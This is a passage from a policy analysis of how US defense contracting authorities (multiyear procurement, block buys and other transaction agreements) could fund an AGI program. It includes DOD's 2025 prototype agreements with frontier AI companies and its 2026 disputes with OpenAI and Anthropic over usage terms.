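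The authorization act barred DOD from certifying a Tomahawk contract until it had certified one for a group of cheaper missiles, but those missiles were not among the eight that the appropriators approved. DOD could presumably start with a cheaper-missile contract small enough not to need the appropriators' approval. An AGI program could run into a similar mismatch if two sets of committees wrote its authority separately.

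### The $58.6 billion Patriot contract

The largest of the new munitions deals covers the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor that the Patriot air defense system fires at incoming missiles. In January 2026 DOD and Lockheed Martin announced a seven-year framework to raise production capacity to 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, more than triple the existing rate. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin announce plans to triple PAC-3 production* (2026) noted that there was no contract yet. The company expected the initial award with the 2026 appropriations.

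A one-year award followed in April. On July 29 the Army replaced it with a seven-year award worth up to $58.6 billion. Lockheed Martin (2026) said the deal would support an increase in jobs from 1,200 to about 1,850.

According to the Army's own announcement, however, *U.S. Army Awards replacing a 1-Year Undefinitized Contract Action* (Ames, 2026), the Army committed no funds when it made the award. The award is an undefinitized contract action, which lets a company begin work before the two sides settle all the terms and the final price. The Army could pay at most $58.6 billion under it, and the full multiyear contract is still to come.

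Defense executives have welcomed these agreements but say they cannot invest heavily in new capacity until Congress appropriates the money (To Vima's *US Awards $58.6B Patriot Missile Production Deal*). Many contract terms for other munitions are still under negotiation. The Army's 2027 budget request includes money for its new agreements, and DOD's acting comptroller says contractors will face penalties for delays (Defense Daily's *Army's FY '27 Budget Backs Munitions Boost Frameworks*). In May the House Armed Services Committee proposed further contracts of up to seven years (Bloomberg Government's *Armed Services Panel Seeks to Ramp Up Tomahawks, Key Missiles*, 2026).

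The Patriot interceptor is about as good a candidate for multiyear procurement as DOD has, with a proven design, a working production line and strong political support. If its manufacturer still has to wait for yearly appropriations, a multiyear contract alone would probably not persuade an AI company to build a data center that only the government could use.

### What an AGI program could buy this way

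An AGI program would mainly need chips, data centers, cloud services and model training. Multiyear procurement suits some of these much better than others.

A chip already on the market has a stable design and a known price, so DOD could probably sign a two-year contract for a fixed number. A five-year contract is harder to justify. A contract for today's chip would meet the stable-design requirement, but the government would be buying old hardware in the final years. A contract for whatever chip is best at the time would have no stable design, and the supplier could not easily fix a price. The munitions rule on replacing obsolete parts would not clearly solve this, because a faster chip is a new product rather than a substitute for a part that has gone out of production.

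The other tests also cause problems. DOD would have to estimate how many chips it needs for the whole period, even though better training methods could sharply change the number. The industrial stability argument is weak because chipmakers have plenty of commercial customers.

**Data center capacity.** Transformers, generators and cooling systems are probably the best fit for multiyear contracts. Their designs change slowly, manufacturers can quote fixed prices, and the government could reuse the equipment if the AGI program ended. Buildings are a harder fit because section 3501 covers purchases of property and does not mention construction. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a special provision for multiyear contracts to build military housing and child care centers in fiscal year 2026, which suggests its members did not want to rely on the general statute. If the government rented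 space in a company's data center, it would probably be buying a service.

**Cloud services.** A separate statute, section 3531, lets DOD sign service contracts for up to five years using money that would otherwise last only one. It does not require a stable design or a fixed-price contract. The agency must find that it has a continuing need and that the service requires a large initial investment or a specialized workforce that is expensive to assemble. It must also find that the contract would encourage competition and save money. A large computing cluster could probably meet these conditions.

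However, the statute covers only five types of service, and its text in the U.S. Code does not mention cloud computing. The five are running facilities, maintaining complex military equipment, base services such as refuse collection, environmental cleanup, and "specialized training" for people such as pilots and linguists. DOD might argue that operating a government-owned data center counts as running a facility. Renting computing power from a company's own data center would be harder to fit into any of the five types. A 2017 pilot program allowed DOD to sign up to five contracts lasting as long as ten years, but only for the same types of service.

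The statute also limits how much of a company's investment the government should pay for. If a building has a useful commercial life of 20 years, a five-year contract should cover no more than a quarter of its cost. The same contract could cover the full cost of chips that will be obsolete in five years. A drafter who adds cloud computing to the list should probably keep this rule, since the company could rent the building to other customers once the contract ends. Service contracts above $500 million would still need specific approval from Congress.

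**Training a new model** fits neither statute. The design is not stable, because the purpose is to create something that does not yet exist, and there are no earlier deliveries to show whether the cost estimate is realistic. Research is also not one of the five eligible types of service.

Whether an agency can get a fixed price depends on what it buys. A company could offer to run a stated number of chips for 90 days at a fixed price, because it can estimate the cost of the hardware and electricity. But the government would have to pay even if the resulting model was disappointing. A fixed price for AGI itself would make the company bear the risk of failure, and few would accept that risk without charging a great deal.

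| Purchase | Stable-design test | Fixed-price test |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already on sale | Passes | Passes |
| The best chips available each year | Fails | Probably fails |
| Power and cooling equipment | Passes | Passes |
| Cloud services | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Training a new model | Fails | Passes only for a set amount of computing |

### Block buy contracting

The Navy had a similar problem with the Virginia-class submarine in 1997. It wanted to put the first four boats, which it planned to buy between fiscal years 1998 and 2002, under one contract to reduce their cost. But it had not started building any of them and could not show that the design was stable. Congress passed a special provision allowing the single contract, an approach observers later called block buy contracting.

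No permanent statute governs block buys, so the program does not have to pass the section 3501 tests or win approval in two acts, and the contract can last longer than five years. But if the program wants to buy parts in bulk, the special provision must explicitly allow it, and the savings will be smaller without those purchases. A drafter should also describe the contract in full, because "block buy" sometimes means funding two or more ships in one year.

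Block buys are less likely than multiyear contracts to include a cancellation payment, but ending one can still be expensive. Besides the usual payment for work already done, the company can claim some of the money it invested expecting later orders. An AGI program should not assume it can end a block buy for free just because the contract has no cancellation ceiling. The lack of a ceiling may also make it harder for Congress to know the possible cost in advance.

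By late 2025, the Navy had used block buys in only four shipbuilding programs. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker is arguably another example, because its fixed-price development contract included a commitment to buy minimum numbers of aircraft in later years. In one respect, the tanker contract is closer to an AGI program than the submarine contract is, because it combined development with a promise to buy the result.

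Block buys are the best precedent for an AGI program because they show that Congress can drop the stable-design test for a purchase it wants. But the Navy knew how to build submarines and could ask Congress for four, while nobody can yet say what finished AGI would consist of or how many training runs it would take. The precedent supports a special provision for a specific purchase, such as three computing clusters of a stated size, much better than it supports an open-ended contract to develop AGI.

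### What "broad" authority would have to waive

If the Commission's "broad multiyear contracting authority" is meant to cover everything an AGI program would buy, Congress would have to waive or change most of the DOD rules:

- The stable-design test and the certification that finished items have arrived at the expected cost, for model training and future generations of chips.
- The requirement to predict quantities for the whole contract.
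- The fixed-price requirement, if the government is to share the risk of developing a new model.
- The list of eligible services, for cloud computing and research.
- The five-year limit, for longer contracts.
- The separate approvals for contracts above $500 million, if officials are to sign without returning to Congress for each one.

Waiving the last item would reduce Congress's control the most. With the other changes alone, lawmakers would still see each large contract before DOD signed it. Congress can let DOD buy experimental technology without waiving the notices or the reporting of cancellation costs.

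Supporters of a permanent statute for block buys argue that it would give program managers a clear process and encourage more savings. Opponents answer that managers might choose block buys to avoid the stricter tests of multiyear procurement. The opponents' concern seems stronger for AGI, because the tests that a broad authority would remove keep the government from committing itself to an unproven product.

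Civilian agencies such as the Energy Department have their own multiyear statute, which covers both property and services. The text under its older number, *41 USC 254c*, requires a need that is "reasonably firm" and a contract that would encourage competition or promote economy. The agency must also commit enough money for either the full contract or its first year plus the estimated cost of termination. This funding rule is stricter than DOD's rule on cancellation costs, but the statute does not limit services to five types. A civilian agency could therefore find it easier than DOD to sign a multiyear cloud contract, provided it had the money to cover termination.

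## Awarding an other transaction agreement, step by step

The multiyear statutes work best for things DOD can describe in advance, which excludes training a new AI model. DOD often uses an OT agreement for that kind of work. Officials and the company start with what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate nearly every term.

An OT agreement still spends appropriated money, so the Antideficiency Act stops DOD from promising more than Congress has provided. Federal law also restricts what DOD can buy through these agreements, from whom and with whose approval.

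### From DARPA's research projects to production

Congress created the authority in 1989 for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), DOD's office for breakthrough technology, which could use it only temporarily and for research. Lawmakers later made the authority permanent, opened it to the whole department and extended it to prototypes and production. In 2017 they told the secretary of defense to establish a preference for OT agreements in science and prototyping programs. DOD committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal year 2016 and more than $18 billion in 2024.

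There are three types of agreement:

- **Research agreements**, under section 4021 of title 10, pay for basic, applied or advanced research. DOD mainly intends them for technology that both the government and commercial companies can use.
- **Prototype agreements**, under section 4022, pay a company to develop something and show that it works for DOD. They made up about 90 percent of the $62.9 billion that DOD committed through prototype and production agreements from 2021 to 2024.
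- **Production agreements** buy more of a successful prototype or keep it in use. DOD can sign one only as a follow-on to a prototype agreement.

An attempt to build AGI is probably more naturally described as research than as a prototype. But DOD and the company both have a reason to call the work a prototype, because a prototype agreement, unlike a research agreement, can let DOD move on to production without a new competition.

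### Defining the prototype

Suppose DOD wants an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in the software of its ships and aircraft. Officials first have to show that the work is a prototype project. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires a project to be "directly relevant" to making DOD personnel more effective or to improving the systems and materials that DOD uses or plans to acquire.

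The definition of a prototype project is broad. It includes a proof of concept, a model, a business process, a new use of commercial technology for defense, and "agile development activity" (usually building software in short cycles). It also includes creating or demonstrating "operational utility", or practical usefulness to the military. Adapting a commercial AI model to repair ship software clearly fits.

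Training a new general-purpose model is harder to justify as a prototype project. DOD could argue that the definition is open-ended, since it lists what a prototype project "includes" and excludes nothing. Congress also widened the statute in 2022 to cover projects that help any DOD personnel, not just military personnel, and a model that can do most mental work would help nearly everyone in the department.

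This argument would cover almost anything. If a general benefit to every office is enough, the words "directly relevant" exclude very little. A prototype is also normally a trial version of something DOD intends to use, but a company training a general-purpose model may be building it mainly for commercial customers. The statute's word "model" does not settle the matter, because it presumably means a trial version of a product, not a neural network.

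An agreement to train a general-purpose model is probably defensible if it names military uses and requires the company to demonstrate them. An agreement whose only stated goal is AGI is much harder to defend. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the law authorizing the program that training such a model counts as a prototype project.

Officials can also define the project too narrowly. A follow-on award has to implement the results of the prototype project, so an agreement limited to ship and aircraft software might not support a later purchase of the same model for intelligence analysis. But if the definition covers everything, nobody will be able to tell when the company has finished the project.

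A program that needed several billion dollars' worth of data centers would have to fund the buildings another way. Section 4022 has a pilot program for prototypes of new construction techniques at military facilities, but DOD can start only two projects a year, not counting repairs, and all the agreements together cannot exceed $300 million. The pilot expires in September 2030.

### Meeting one of the four conditions

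DOD can sign a prototype agreement only if the project meets at least one of these conditions:

1. At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates "to a significant extent".
2. All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
3. Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
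4. The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement, because it allows an arrangement that would not be feasible or appropriate under a contract or brings in suppliers that a contract could not.

A frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models, will usually count as a nontraditional defense contractor. A company of any size qualifies if, for at least a year before DOD asks for proposals, it has not worked on a DOD contract subject to full coverage under the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors record and divide their costs. GAO lists Microsoft, which had $1.7 billion in OT agreements from 2021 to 2024, and the drug company AstraZeneca as nontraditional.

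Selling an existing commercial model to DOD does not normally bring a company under those standards, and neither does an OT agreement. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that Congress doubled the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million, which makes it easier to stay outside them. The most likely way for an AI company to lose its status is to accept a large FAR contract to develop something specially for the government. Officials should therefore recheck each company's status before each new agreement.

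This condition was meant to attract firms that would otherwise avoid defense work, which is a reasonable aim, since some AI developers may well refuse to set up a government accounting system for one customer. But a company can meet the condition without needing the concession. Frontier AI companies signed prototype agreements with DOD in 2025, so they are willing to use this route.

Traditional contractors can use it too. Under DOD's guide to OT agreements, supplying one important new technology can count as significant participation by a nontraditional company. GAO examined 18 weapons projects that used prototype agreements and found that most had a lead contractor such as Raytheon, Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman. A large defense company could lead an AGI project in the same way, with an AI developer as its supplier.

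Cost sharing offers taxpayers more protection. On a $900 million project, the company and its investors would have to pay at least $300 million. Spending before the agreement takes effect generally does not count, so a developer could not count the cost of last year's training run toward its share. A narrow exception covers costs the company incurs during negotiations, if the responsible official finds in writing that they were appropriate.

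Only one of the conditions has to be met, so a nontraditional company does not have to share any of the cost. This seems generous when the company can also sell the resulting model to other customers. A drafter could require cost sharing for general-purpose models regardless of who builds them, although companies might then ask for more control over the model in return.

### Getting approval

The level of approval depends on how much DOD expects to pay, including all options.

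| Agreement | Expected cost | Who must approve in writing | Notice to the defense committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Up to $100 million | Section 4022 requires no special approval | None |
| Prototype | Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | None |
| Prototype | Over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before DOD uses the authority |
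| Follow-on production | Over $100 million | A service acquisition executive or either of two under secretaries | When DOD uses the authority |

The head of a contracting activity runs the organization that awards the agreement. The directors of DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, can give any of these approvals for their own agencies.

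For a prototype between $100 million and $500 million, the official must find that an OT agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, and for large follow-on awards, the agreement must be essential to "critical national security objectives". The Commission has already described AGI in similar terms, so officials would probably have little trouble making that finding for an AGI program.

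In December 2024, Congress allowed lower-ranking officials to approve large prototype agreements. Previously, an agreement above $500 million needed approval from DOD's under secretary for acquisition or its under secretary for research, and one above $100 million needed approval from the senior procurement executive. The change saves time. Officials closer to a project may understand it better, but they may also be more eager for it to go ahead.

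The officials who approve prototype agreements cannot delegate the decision. Congress has relaxed this kind of rule before, in a March 2020 provision for COVID-19 work recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code.

If DOD expects to pay $450 million for the software repair system and wants an option for another $100 million of work, the total is $550 million. The senior procurement executive then has to approve the agreement, and DOD has to notify Congress and wait 30 days. Officials in a hurry could leave the option out and add the work later, or describe it as a separate project. The statute counts the cost that DOD expects, so deliberately splitting a project would defeat the statute's purpose, but an AGI program would offer many plausible ways to divide the work. A drafter could prevent this by applying the thresholds to the program's total payments to each company.

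### Finding the company

By law, DOD must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable" for prototype agreements, but it can largely choose the method. Officials can publish a description of the problem, ask for short proposals and invite the best companies to present their ideas in person. They can also share draft terms with a company and revise them together, while the FAR restricts such conversations during a formal competition.

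DOD can approach companies directly or go through a consortium, a group whose members work in a particular field of technology. A management organization, usually a nonprofit, recruits the members, sends them DOD's requests for proposals and handles administration for a fee. Consortia accounted for half of DOD's prototype spending under OT agreements from 2021 to 2024.

A consortium is useful when DOD does not know who might have a solution. The Space Enterprise Consortium, for example, had 629 members, 534 of them nontraditional contractors. Officials can reach all the members at once and may discover a small specialist they had never heard of. But DOD pays for the service, and a company outside the consortium may not see the opportunity in time.

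A consortium would probably add little to the development of AGI itself, because DOD already knows which few companies train the most capable models and can contact them directly. A consortium would be more useful for surrounding work, such as security testing or specialized data, where hundreds of small firms might be able to contribute.

Choosing one AI lab without a competition would be faster than either route, but it would prevent DOD from awarding a noncompetitive follow-on later. DOD can award one only if it chose the participants in the original prototype agreement competitively.

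DOD can also pay several companies to build competing prototypes. The Space Force did this in September 2023, when it chose four teams to develop software for controlling missile warning satellites. Competition lets DOD compare prototypes and gives it a second supplier if one fails, but it is much more expensive when each prototype is a frontier AI model. DOD could limit the cost by starting with small projects at several companies and funding a large training run at only one or two.

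### Negotiating the terms

Once DOD has chosen a company, the two sides have to write the protections that a FAR contract would contain automatically. If officials forget to ask for one, the government may not have it.

**Price.** DOD can pay a fixed amount for each milestone the company reaches, or it can reimburse costs. Milestone payments are simpler and do not require a government accounting system. But as with a fixed price for computing, DOD could pay for a disappointing model unless it holds back part of the money until the model passes agreed tests.

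Officials also have to decide how much cost information to demand. One official who had signed a production OT agreement told GAO that the government would have negotiated a better deal under a FAR contract, partly because the company would have had to reveal more about its costs.

**Intellectual property.** The developer will want to keep exclusive control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model. DOD will want to be sure it can keep using the system if the developer raises its prices or leaves the defense business. The agreement could give DOD a copy of the weights to run on its own computers, with no right to pass them to a competitor. If the agreement does not cover DOD's continued use, the developer will be in a very strong position in the follow-on negotiations.

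Congress may soon limit the room for negotiation. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the government "government purpose rights" in technical data and software by default. These rights generally let the government use the material and share it with other contractors for government work. The provision covers contracts and any "other agreement", which could include OT agreements. AI developers would probably fight any reading that let DOD give their model weights to a rival. The Senate committee's version covers only noncommercial products and services.

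**Audit.** If an agreement provides for payments above $5 million, it must normally let GAO examine all participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. A company is exempt if it has not given any government body audit access in the previous year. If a company's only recent government agreements were OT or cooperative agreements, GAO can see only the types of records that those agreements made available. The head of the contracting activity can also waive the requirement after notifying Congress and GAO. DOD's own auditors are harder to involve under an OT agreement than under a FAR contract, so officials who want them to check an AI company's costs should write that into the agreement.

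**Termination.** A company generally cannot withdraw from a FAR contract, but some OT agreements let either side leave. In an AGI program, this right could be valuable if a developer concluded that further training was dangerous, but it would also let a company leave because a commercial customer had offered more for the same computing power. The agreement could allow withdrawal for specified safety reasons and require a company that leaves for any other reason to return money for unfinished work.

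**Disputes.** An OT agreement does not include the standard FAR process for resolving disagreements, so the parties need to agree on one. The most likely dispute over an AI model is whether it passed a test, so it would make sense to name an independent evaluator before training starts, when neither side knows the result.

Good terms depend heavily on the people who negotiate them. Section 4021 requires DOD to adequately train staff who handle these agreements. Even so, one DOD organization told GAO that it had turned down some requests for production agreements because it lacked experienced officials. Officials in an AGI program would have to negotiate unfamiliar terms with some of the best-funded companies in the world.

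### Deciding whether the prototype succeeded

DOD can award a noncompetitive follow-on only if the participants "successfully completed" the prototype project. The statute does not define success and leaves DOD to decide whether a project succeeded. In a consortium, DOD can judge each project separately, so a company that succeeds does not have to wait for the others.

Officials should define success in the agreement, before they spend the money and become attached to the result. To pass, the software repair system might have to find 90 percent of the flaws in a set of programs that the company has not seen, without introducing new ones. No single test would be enough for a general-purpose model. A high score on an exam would not show that the model could plan a supply operation, and a company that knew the questions could train the model to answer them.

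A trial can show clearly that a design does not work. In 2019 the Army signed an OT agreement to develop a longer-range howitzer. Testing showed that the new gun tube and turret could not withstand repeated firing, so the Army stopped the work before production. GAO attributes the failure to immature technology, not to the type of agreement. DOD officials said more generally that a well-written OT agreement cannot rescue a badly planned purchase.

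DOD can also move from prototype to production too early. In 2018 it signed a prototype agreement for a computer system to support background investigations, with full deployment planned for 2019. The responsible agency awarded a production agreement in 2021 and had committed $324 million to it by April 2025. GAO found that the program had been delayed several times and lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate. An AI program could easily run into the same problem, because a system can do well in a demonstration and still fail in everyday use.

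### Buying the result

If the prototype succeeds, DOD can award follow-on production without competition, through either another OT agreement or a FAR contract. It can do this even if it did not mention the possibility when it asked for proposals.

The term "production" fits AI models poorly, since copying one costs almost nothing. Congress clarified it in December 2024 by defining a follow-on award as one to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results for continued or wider use by DOD. Running or maintaining a successful model for the whole department should qualify. Training a much more capable successor is less likely to qualify, because that would be a new attempt that could fail.

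The main advantage of both follow-on routes is that DOD does not have to hold another competition. Officials in GAO's sample cared more about this than about the type of agreement they would use afterward.

Production OT agreements are easier for companies that have never used government accounting rules. DOD has mostly used them for software, information technology and modified commercial products. They can also last longer than the five years normally allowed under multiyear procurement. The Army gave Microsoft a 10-year production agreement, worth up to $21.9 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. It cut back the program after technical problems and had committed only about $1.4 billion by April 2025. An AI company with a similar agreement could not count on receiving the maximum value.

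A FAR contract gives the government the standard protections and usually more information about costs. Some Army officials wanted to use OT agreements for production, but their leaders told them the projects were too expensive. Moving to a FAR contract took up to three months longer for some projects because nontraditional companies had to meet unfamiliar cost requirements.

Of the 18 projects GAO examined, only two planned to use the follow-on authority. Ten had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts without it, mainly because they needed further development and testing first. Two planned to rely on prototype agreements alone. The other four, including the cancelled howitzer, had not settled on a production route.

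The two that relied on prototype agreements were both satellite projects and may be the closest match for AI. The Space Development Agency builds satellites to last five years and replaces them with improved versions, each under new prototype agreements. An AGI program could treat each generation of models the same way, which would let DOD change suppliers and set new tests every time. But GAO has warned that this approach could lead the agency to keep investing in new versions before the earlier ones have delivered what it promised.

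The case for moving an AI company to a FAR contract has also weakened since GAO's report. Section 1826 of the fiscal year 2026 authorization act exempts nontraditional contractors from several requirements for certified cost or pricing data, cost principles and business systems. A FAR contract would still give the government its usual right to terminate, but unless DOD lifts the exemption, the government might not learn much more about a developer's costs than it would under an OT agreement. According to Crowell & Moring, DOD can lift it only if the head of the contracting activity decides to do so and Congress is notified.

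### How long an award takes

Supporters often say OT agreements are fast. In GAO's sample of 18 projects, officials reported award times of about 1 to 16 months. An earlier GAO review found that 11 prototype agreements took 45 to 370 days to award. Agreements for COVID-19 vaccines took between 27 days and eight months.

The time savings seem to come mostly from simpler procedures. One official said companies usually needed one to two months to submit proposals for an OT agreement, compared with three to six for a FAR contract. One project saved at least three months by having companies present their proposals in person. Several Army officials said internal reviews were at least two months shorter.

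These are officials' own estimates, and nobody awarded the same project both ways to compare. DOD's guide calls it a myth that OT agreements are always faster. Because every term is negotiable, negotiations can take longer than they would for a standard contract. That risk is high for an AGI program, where deciding who owns the weights could alone take months. An agency could save time by publishing a draft agreement with its preferred terms at the start and negotiating only the points that companies object to.

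### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The administration has pushed DOD to use these agreements more often. In March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for projects in DOD's software acquisition pathway, which is meant to deliver software quickly and in stages. In April the president issued an executive order directing DOD to prefer OT agreements more broadly. Neither directive can waive section 4022, so a software project still has to be a prototype, meet one of the four conditions and get the required approval.

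The fiscal year 2026 authorization act mostly changed related authorities. Section 1823 makes it easier to award a follow-on contract without competition after a "commercial solutions opening", in which DOD describes a problem and companies propose commercial answers. The authority previously covered only innovative products and services, but it now covers all commercial ones. DOD still has to justify the award. DOD could use this authority to test an AI model already on the market and then buy it widely without an OT agreement.

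According to GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, section 1831 extends DOD's power to buy items for experimental purposes to cover experimentation and prototyping, and loosens the limits on when DOD can use it. This may give officials another way to buy equipment or software for trials, but it does not replace the follow-on rules in section 4022.

The FoRGED Act, a 2025 bill to reform defense purchasing, would have gone further by letting DOD sign production OT agreements for "emergent or proven technology" without a prototype agreement first. Contracting officials told GAO that this could attract more nontraditional companies, but warned that DOD would lose the prototype stage, when it learns whether the technology meets its needs.

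A similar Senate bill, S. 2135, summarized in Congress Docket's *A bill to modify other transaction authority, and for other purposes*, would have limited the new authority to technology that had worked in a relevant environment and needed no further development. DOD would have had to show exceptional circumstances and an urgent military need. The bill would also have replaced the separate approval levels for agreements above $100 million with a single level.

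Under those limits, DOD could have bought a finished AI model but could not have paid to develop AGI. The argument for skipping a formal prototype is fairly strong for a commercial model that millions of people already use. DOD would still need to test the model on classified systems and military tasks, where commercial use may not predict how well it performs.

The proposal did not become law. The amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the statute updated in September 2026, show that the 2026 act only corrected a spelling in section 4022, so a production OT agreement still requires a successful prototype.

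Congress is considering further changes in the authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its version on July 22, according to Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). As Field described the bill shortly before the vote, section 823 would base decisions about prototype agreements on performance, speed and how well a project matches the capability DOD needs. It would also encourage officials to consider whether an agreement would bring in more nontraditional companies or small businesses. If these criteria replaced the four conditions, an AI developer's status as nontraditional would matter much less.

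A program can build a successful prototype and then lack the money to produce it. Section 833 of the House bill would address this by letting the officials who manage groups of related programs move up to 10 percent of their research budgets into procurement. An AGI program with a $2 billion research budget could move $200 million to start using a successful model without waiting for a new appropriation.

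The Senate committee was more cautious. Section 817 of its bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require DOD to report OT projects on the government's public spending website. Another section would withhold some travel money until the secretary of defense reports on how the department is carrying out its software policy, including the use of OT agreements as the default. The committee apparently doubts that DOD is fully using its existing authority.

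The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, MeriTalk reported in June, but by early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted a final version. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's defense spending bill, still refers to the authorization act by its Senate bill number. Anyone drafting an AGI program now should work from the existing section 4022 and check the final act before relying on the proposed changes.

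## The agreements already signed with frontier AI companies

DOD has already used OT agreements with the companies that an AGI program would probably approach first. In the summer of 2025 it signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and within eight months it was in a public dispute with one of them.

### The four agreements of 2025

DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the OpenAI award in June 2025 and the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Each has a ceiling of $200 million. The office said it wanted to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. Agentic AI carries out tasks, such as making a booking, as well as producing text.

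The ceiling is the most DOD can pay, and the total would reach $800 million only if the office used every option in all four agreements. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements run for two years, so they should end around mid-2027 unless DOD extends them.

The announcements gave little detail about the work. More came out in 2026, when a news outlet sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes agreements to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The possible uses range from logistics to "warfighting". DOD evidently interprets "prototype" broadly, as the statute allows.

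Much of the work consists of exchanging information:

- The companies give DOD access to their best language models and brief officials on how the models perform and what future ones may do.
- DOD can give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
- Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.
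- The companies forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that DOD can avoid "strategic surprise".

Google also agreed to teach seminars on responsible AI and to brief DOD on how adversaries use the technology.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. DOD still has good reason to ask them, because they know more than anyone else about models still in development. But the conflict would be worse in an AGI program, where the same companies could advise the government on how close AGI is and then collect the money for building it. The program would need to pay someone independent to check the companies' advice.

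The agreements refer to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for problems such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, and nothing in the reporting suggests that DOD was paying any of the four companies to train a new one from scratch. The agreements therefore avoid the question of whether training a general-purpose model counts as a prototype project.

### How the agreements grew

DOD and the companies later amended the agreements and added deliverables, which the government redacted. The best-documented change is an OpenAI amendment dated February 27, 2026, which extended the work to classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. The government redacted all the text of the amendment's "System Oversight" section.

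The amendment shows how much a prototype agreement can expand. The more widely the military uses a prototype, the more the arrangement resembles production. DOD can normally award production work without a new competition only after deciding that the prototype succeeded. It could put off that decision for years by expanding an AGI program through amendments. Congress could prevent this by requiring DOD to make the decision before using a model outside the original trial.

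DOD also reached follow-up agreements with Google and xAI for classified networks, and in May 2026 it had such agreements with eight companies. The Intercept had received documents for only one of these classified-network deals, OpenAI's, and was still waiting for equivalent documents from the others. The form of OpenAI's agreement is therefore weak evidence of what DOD signed with the other companies. A company that supplies a model through a commercial contract, or through another contractor's platform, may have quite different rights.

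### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the released documents, labeled "P00003", caused a dispute over whether OpenAI had agreed to it. AI models often decline requests that their developers consider dangerous, but the document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that OpenAI's deliverables were to include testing and refining these models.

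OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Its spokesperson said that DOD had proposed the language in an earlier draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the final agreement did not contain it. A DOD spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The outlet had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded "P00003", but does not show which text it accepted.

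The denials may well be right, since agencies do release the wrong file. DOD's statement covers only active contracts, so it leaves open the possibility of an earlier signed version, but OpenAI's denial rules that out. The February 27 amendment uses the same heading for the testing work, but the text beneath it is redacted. Publishing the signed clause would resolve the question.

The draft, whatever its outcome, shows that a limit on a model's behavior can be negotiated as a technical specification. A lawmaker who read only the section on permitted uses could miss such a limit.

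### The break with Anthropic

The quarrel with Anthropic was over a similar question, whether a company can exclude uses that the government considers lawful. The fullest account of the facts is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August.

Anthropic's usage policy for DOD had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see or block DOD's requests to its model, Claude. While the limits were in force, DOD gave the company a top secret facility clearance and the 2025 prototype agreement.

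In the fall of 2025, DOD and Anthropic began discussing wider use of Claude on DOD's GenAI.mil platform. DOD asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth required every DOD contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" as a term.

DOD argued that a private company should not hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told DOD in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help DOD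 move to another supplier.

DOD's worry about needing permission during an operation is reasonable, but it applies more to the telephone call than to the exclusions. A commander who knows in advance that a system may not be used for autonomous strikes can plan to use something else.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that lets DOD exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that DOD might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The same Act authorizes the DX ratings that the Commission requested in 2024, so an AGI program's suppliers could face a similar threat.

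Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave DOD and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. But negotiations continued, and on March 4, the day after DOD formalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

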